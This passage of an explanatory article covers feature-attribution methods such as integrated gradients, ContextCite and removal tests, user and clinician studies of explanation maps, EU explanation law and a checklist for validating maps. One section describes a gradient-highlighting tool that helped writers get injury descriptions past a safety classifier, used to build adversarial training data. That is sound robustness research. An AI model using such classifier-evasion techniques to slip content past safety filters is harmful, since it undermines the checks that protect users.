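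IG's scores also failed to add up to the change in output on OLMoE, as completeness requires. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks. As IG fades the embeddings in, the router switches blocks and the output jumps. A function that is 0 up to the middle of the path and 1 afterwards has a gradient of zero on both sides of the jump, so IG would assign no credit for a change of 1. The gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Fixing the router's choices reduced it to 17% with 200 steps. The rankings were still informative, since deleting tokens in order of their scores lowered the output faster than random deletion for 91% of the tokens Nguyen explained. The size of the gap was a poor guide to how well a ranking did.

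Nguyen works for Guide Labs, whose own model, Steerling, has no such router. The tests also cover only short answers. In a long answer, the words already written would probably get an even larger share of the credit.

### Removing parts of the prompt

In removal, the user deletes a word, sentence or document from the prompt and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. This requires only the answer's probability, not the model's weights as gradient methods do, so it also works for some models that run on a company's servers. Deleting larger units takes fewer runs of the model, since a prompt of 2,000 tokens might have only 80 sentences, and deleting a whole sentence usually leaves readable text.

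When two sentences, A and B, contain the same fact, deleting one unit at a time gives both an attribution score of zero. ContextCite instead deletes random groups of sources and fits a linear model that predicts the answer's log probability, or a similar score, from which sources remain. Suppose the answer's score is 1 if A or B is present and 0 if neither is. The score averages 1 when A is present and 0.5 when A is absent, because B is present half the time. The linear model gives each sentence a weight of 0.5, but it predicts 0.25 instead of 0 when both are absent.

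Shilpika and colleagues avoid deletion altogether. They compare the probability of the response $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its probability when token $\mu$ is unknown:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ with token } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator averages over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. Take "The capital of France is" and the response "Paris", and suppose the model considers France, Germany and Italy the only candidates, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 after France and 0 after the others, the denominator is 0.18 and "France" scores $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. "Of" would score almost zero, because the model can guess it from its neighbours, which leaves the average nearly unchanged. A user who wants to know which words carry information might like that,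 but a low score doesn't mean the model ignores "of". The method also needs many probabilities for each token, which are easiest to get by running the model locally, and the original tests covered only seven prompts.

For closed models, Chlenski and colleagues could work from log probabilities, because the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. If "yes" and "no" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, their log-odds are $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If removing a sentence makes the two equally likely, the log-odds fall to 0 and the sentence scores 1.1. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models, whose providers don't return log probabilities.

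An open model is not a dependable substitute for a closed one. For a typical pair, the open model's log-odds accounted for 67% of the variance in the closed model's, but the figure for removal effects was only 40%. Some of the 67% also reflects only agreement about the right answer. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, the log-odds figure for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o fell from 66% to 42% for "yes" questions and 35% for "no" questions.

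When a provider returns only text, a user can try training a separate model to attribute the response to parts of the prompt. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) first train a network to distinguish a language model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. They then train a second network to pick the prompt sentences that fit a chosen sentence of the response. Once trained, the second network needs no further calls to the language model. But it learns from what tends to occur together, as Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge, so it could pick a sentence that fits the response but had no effect on it. They reject the simpler option of asking the language model to explain itself, because the explanation would come from the same process that the user wants to check.

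| Access | Method | Runs of the model per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Integrated gradients | One forward and backward pass per step |
| Probability of a given answer | Deleting one unit at a time | One per unit |
| Probability of a given answer | ContextCite | One per random group of sources |
| Probabilities for many tokens | Averaging over replacements | Many per token |
| Text only | Trained stand-in | None, after training |

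### Predicting what a model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than \$50,000. Each student used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME and Anchor came from earlier work. Hase and Bansal adapted two others from image models, one based on similar examples and one on edits that would change the prediction. The fifth combined the other four.

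In the first test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second test, students saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output on an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was right half the time, because otherwise a student could have scored well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model.

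The 2,166 responses contain little evidence that explanations helped. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71%, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20. On film reviews, LIME added 1 point. None of the other combinations of method and data showed a clear gain. With ten combinations, at least one result as strong as LIME's gain on the income data would occur by chance roughly 13% of the time, so that result needs to be replicated. In the test with edited inputs, the explanations based on similar examples added 9.5 points.

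One film review shows how a list of important words can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04, and a constant of 0.91 made up most of the score. Replacing three words in the review turned the prediction negative, but the weights gave no sign that this would happen. Only 7 of the 13 students who saw any kind of explanation predicted the change.

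The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict whether they got the next answer right. Nor were the ratings significantly lower when the model was wrong. Hase and Bansal had asked them to ignore correctness, so this doesn't directly test whether explanations help people catch errors. It does suggest that explanations of wrong predictions can look about as good as explanations of right ones.

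None of the five methods used gradients, so the study provides no direct evidence about saliency maps or IG. Researchers still use the study's second test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to language models, comparing feature attributions put into words with the models' own stated reasons.

### Doctors with and without maps

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts did better on both. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile.

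In one study from the review, 35 neurosurgeons were 87.7% accurate when they saw a model's prediction and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, a difference too small to matter much. Most of the benefit usually comes from the prediction. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the model's prediction, and adding an explanation brought no further significant gain. A later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain, from 79.9% to 82.7% among 76 dermatologists, of whom 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations in both experiments imitated a dermatologist's reasoning, so plain heat maps might do worse.

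A map can also do harm. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* summarises a study in which ophthalmologists graded retinopathy with a model's predictions and IG heat maps. Their accuracy rose overall but fell for patients without the disease. The highlighted spots may have made healthy eyes look suspicious, although the predictions alone could also have misled the ophthalmologists.

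The most favourable result comes from a study with a weak design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already read every scan once without the map.

Other researchers compare maps with a radiologist's outline of the disease. *MedicalPatchNet* counts a hit if the highest-scoring point of a map for a chest X-ray falls inside the outline. Radiologists did substantially better than the saliency methods. The result matters to anyone who wants to use a map to find disease, but comparisons with hand-drawn outlines don't test faithfulness.

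In many papers, clinicians judge only whether the maps look sensible. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5. They also found that 9% of the maps highlighted artefacts, which a developer could investigate. But all 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review can't show whether a doctor would notice from a map that a prediction was wrong.

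### Finding inputs that fool a classifier

The clearest benefit so far comes from a search task in which writers tried to get descriptions of injuries past a classifier that Ziegler and colleagues trained. A passage succeeded if the classifier scored it below 0.05.

The writers' tool computed the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each token's embedding and highlighted the tokens with the longest gradients. The plain gradient suits a writer looking for a small edit, because it shows where the score is most sensitive. Clicking on a token opened a list of plausible replacements from a second language model, sorted by how much each one lowered the score. The writer could tell from the list if changing a highlighted token wouldn't help.

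The tool cut the time writers needed per success against the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13. After Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on successful passages, writers took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The 95% intervals don't overlap in either comparison, and the writers found the task much more frustrating without the tool. The retrained classifier still missed only 2 or 3 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary text.

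These later figures don't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the suggested replacements either, because writers had both or neither.

### What European law requires

European law doesn't require attribution maps. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Recital 71 also mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals only guide the interpretation of the binding articles.

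In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about credit scoring. The company had to explain, in a way the person could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

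A heat map is poorly suited to that question. The impossibility theorem shows that IG and SHAP scores aren't guaranteed to answer it, even for a small change in one feature. A lender can answer it directly by changing the applicant's income in the model and checking the new result.

The EU's AI Act of 2024, whose duties take effect in stages, gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The right doesn't extend to systems that count as high-risk because they are medical devices. The Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, using whatever interpretation tools are available. An attribution map could be one of those tools, but it would not explain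 a decision without an account of how the company used the prediction.

### Checks before showing a map

A careful user starts by writing down the question they want to answer with the map, including the output, the baseline and, for a language model, the parts of the text that can receive credit. Viewers need the same information, because "Compared with a black image, these pixels raised the score for disease" is harder to misread than "the model looked here".

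The next check for IG is whether the scores satisfy completeness and the map stops changing as the number of steps grows. If completeness still fails in a mixture-of-experts model, fixing the router's choices may help. A second reasonable baseline is also worth trying, because a region that stands out with only one baseline may result from the choice of baseline.

The user should then check that the map changes when the network's weights are randomized, and that it doesn't simply resemble the output of an edge detector. Removing the highest-ranked pixels should affect the output more than removing a random region of similar size and shape. The user should test more than one form of removal, since the choice can reverse a ranking. Jia and colleagues recommend reporting the form used, together with the result for a black-box method such as RISE. These tests have to be run on the model being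 explained, because a method that works on one network may fail on another.

If the map suggests that the model relies on a specific feature, such as a watermark, the user can test this by removing the watermark from some images, adding it to others and running the model again. For a language model, the user can run a similar test by replacing a name or date in the prompt with another plausible one, which keeps the text readable.

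A map meant to support decisions also needs to be tested with the people who will use it, on cases that include wrong predictions. The test has to separate the effect of the map from the effect of the prediction. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* does this by having six ophthalmologists grade photographs without AI, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction plus boxes around the evidence. Graders should see the three versions in different orders or on different cases, so that improvement from practice isn't credited to the map. If the map doesn't help more than the prediction alone, or makes people accept more wrong predictions, it is better to leave it out.
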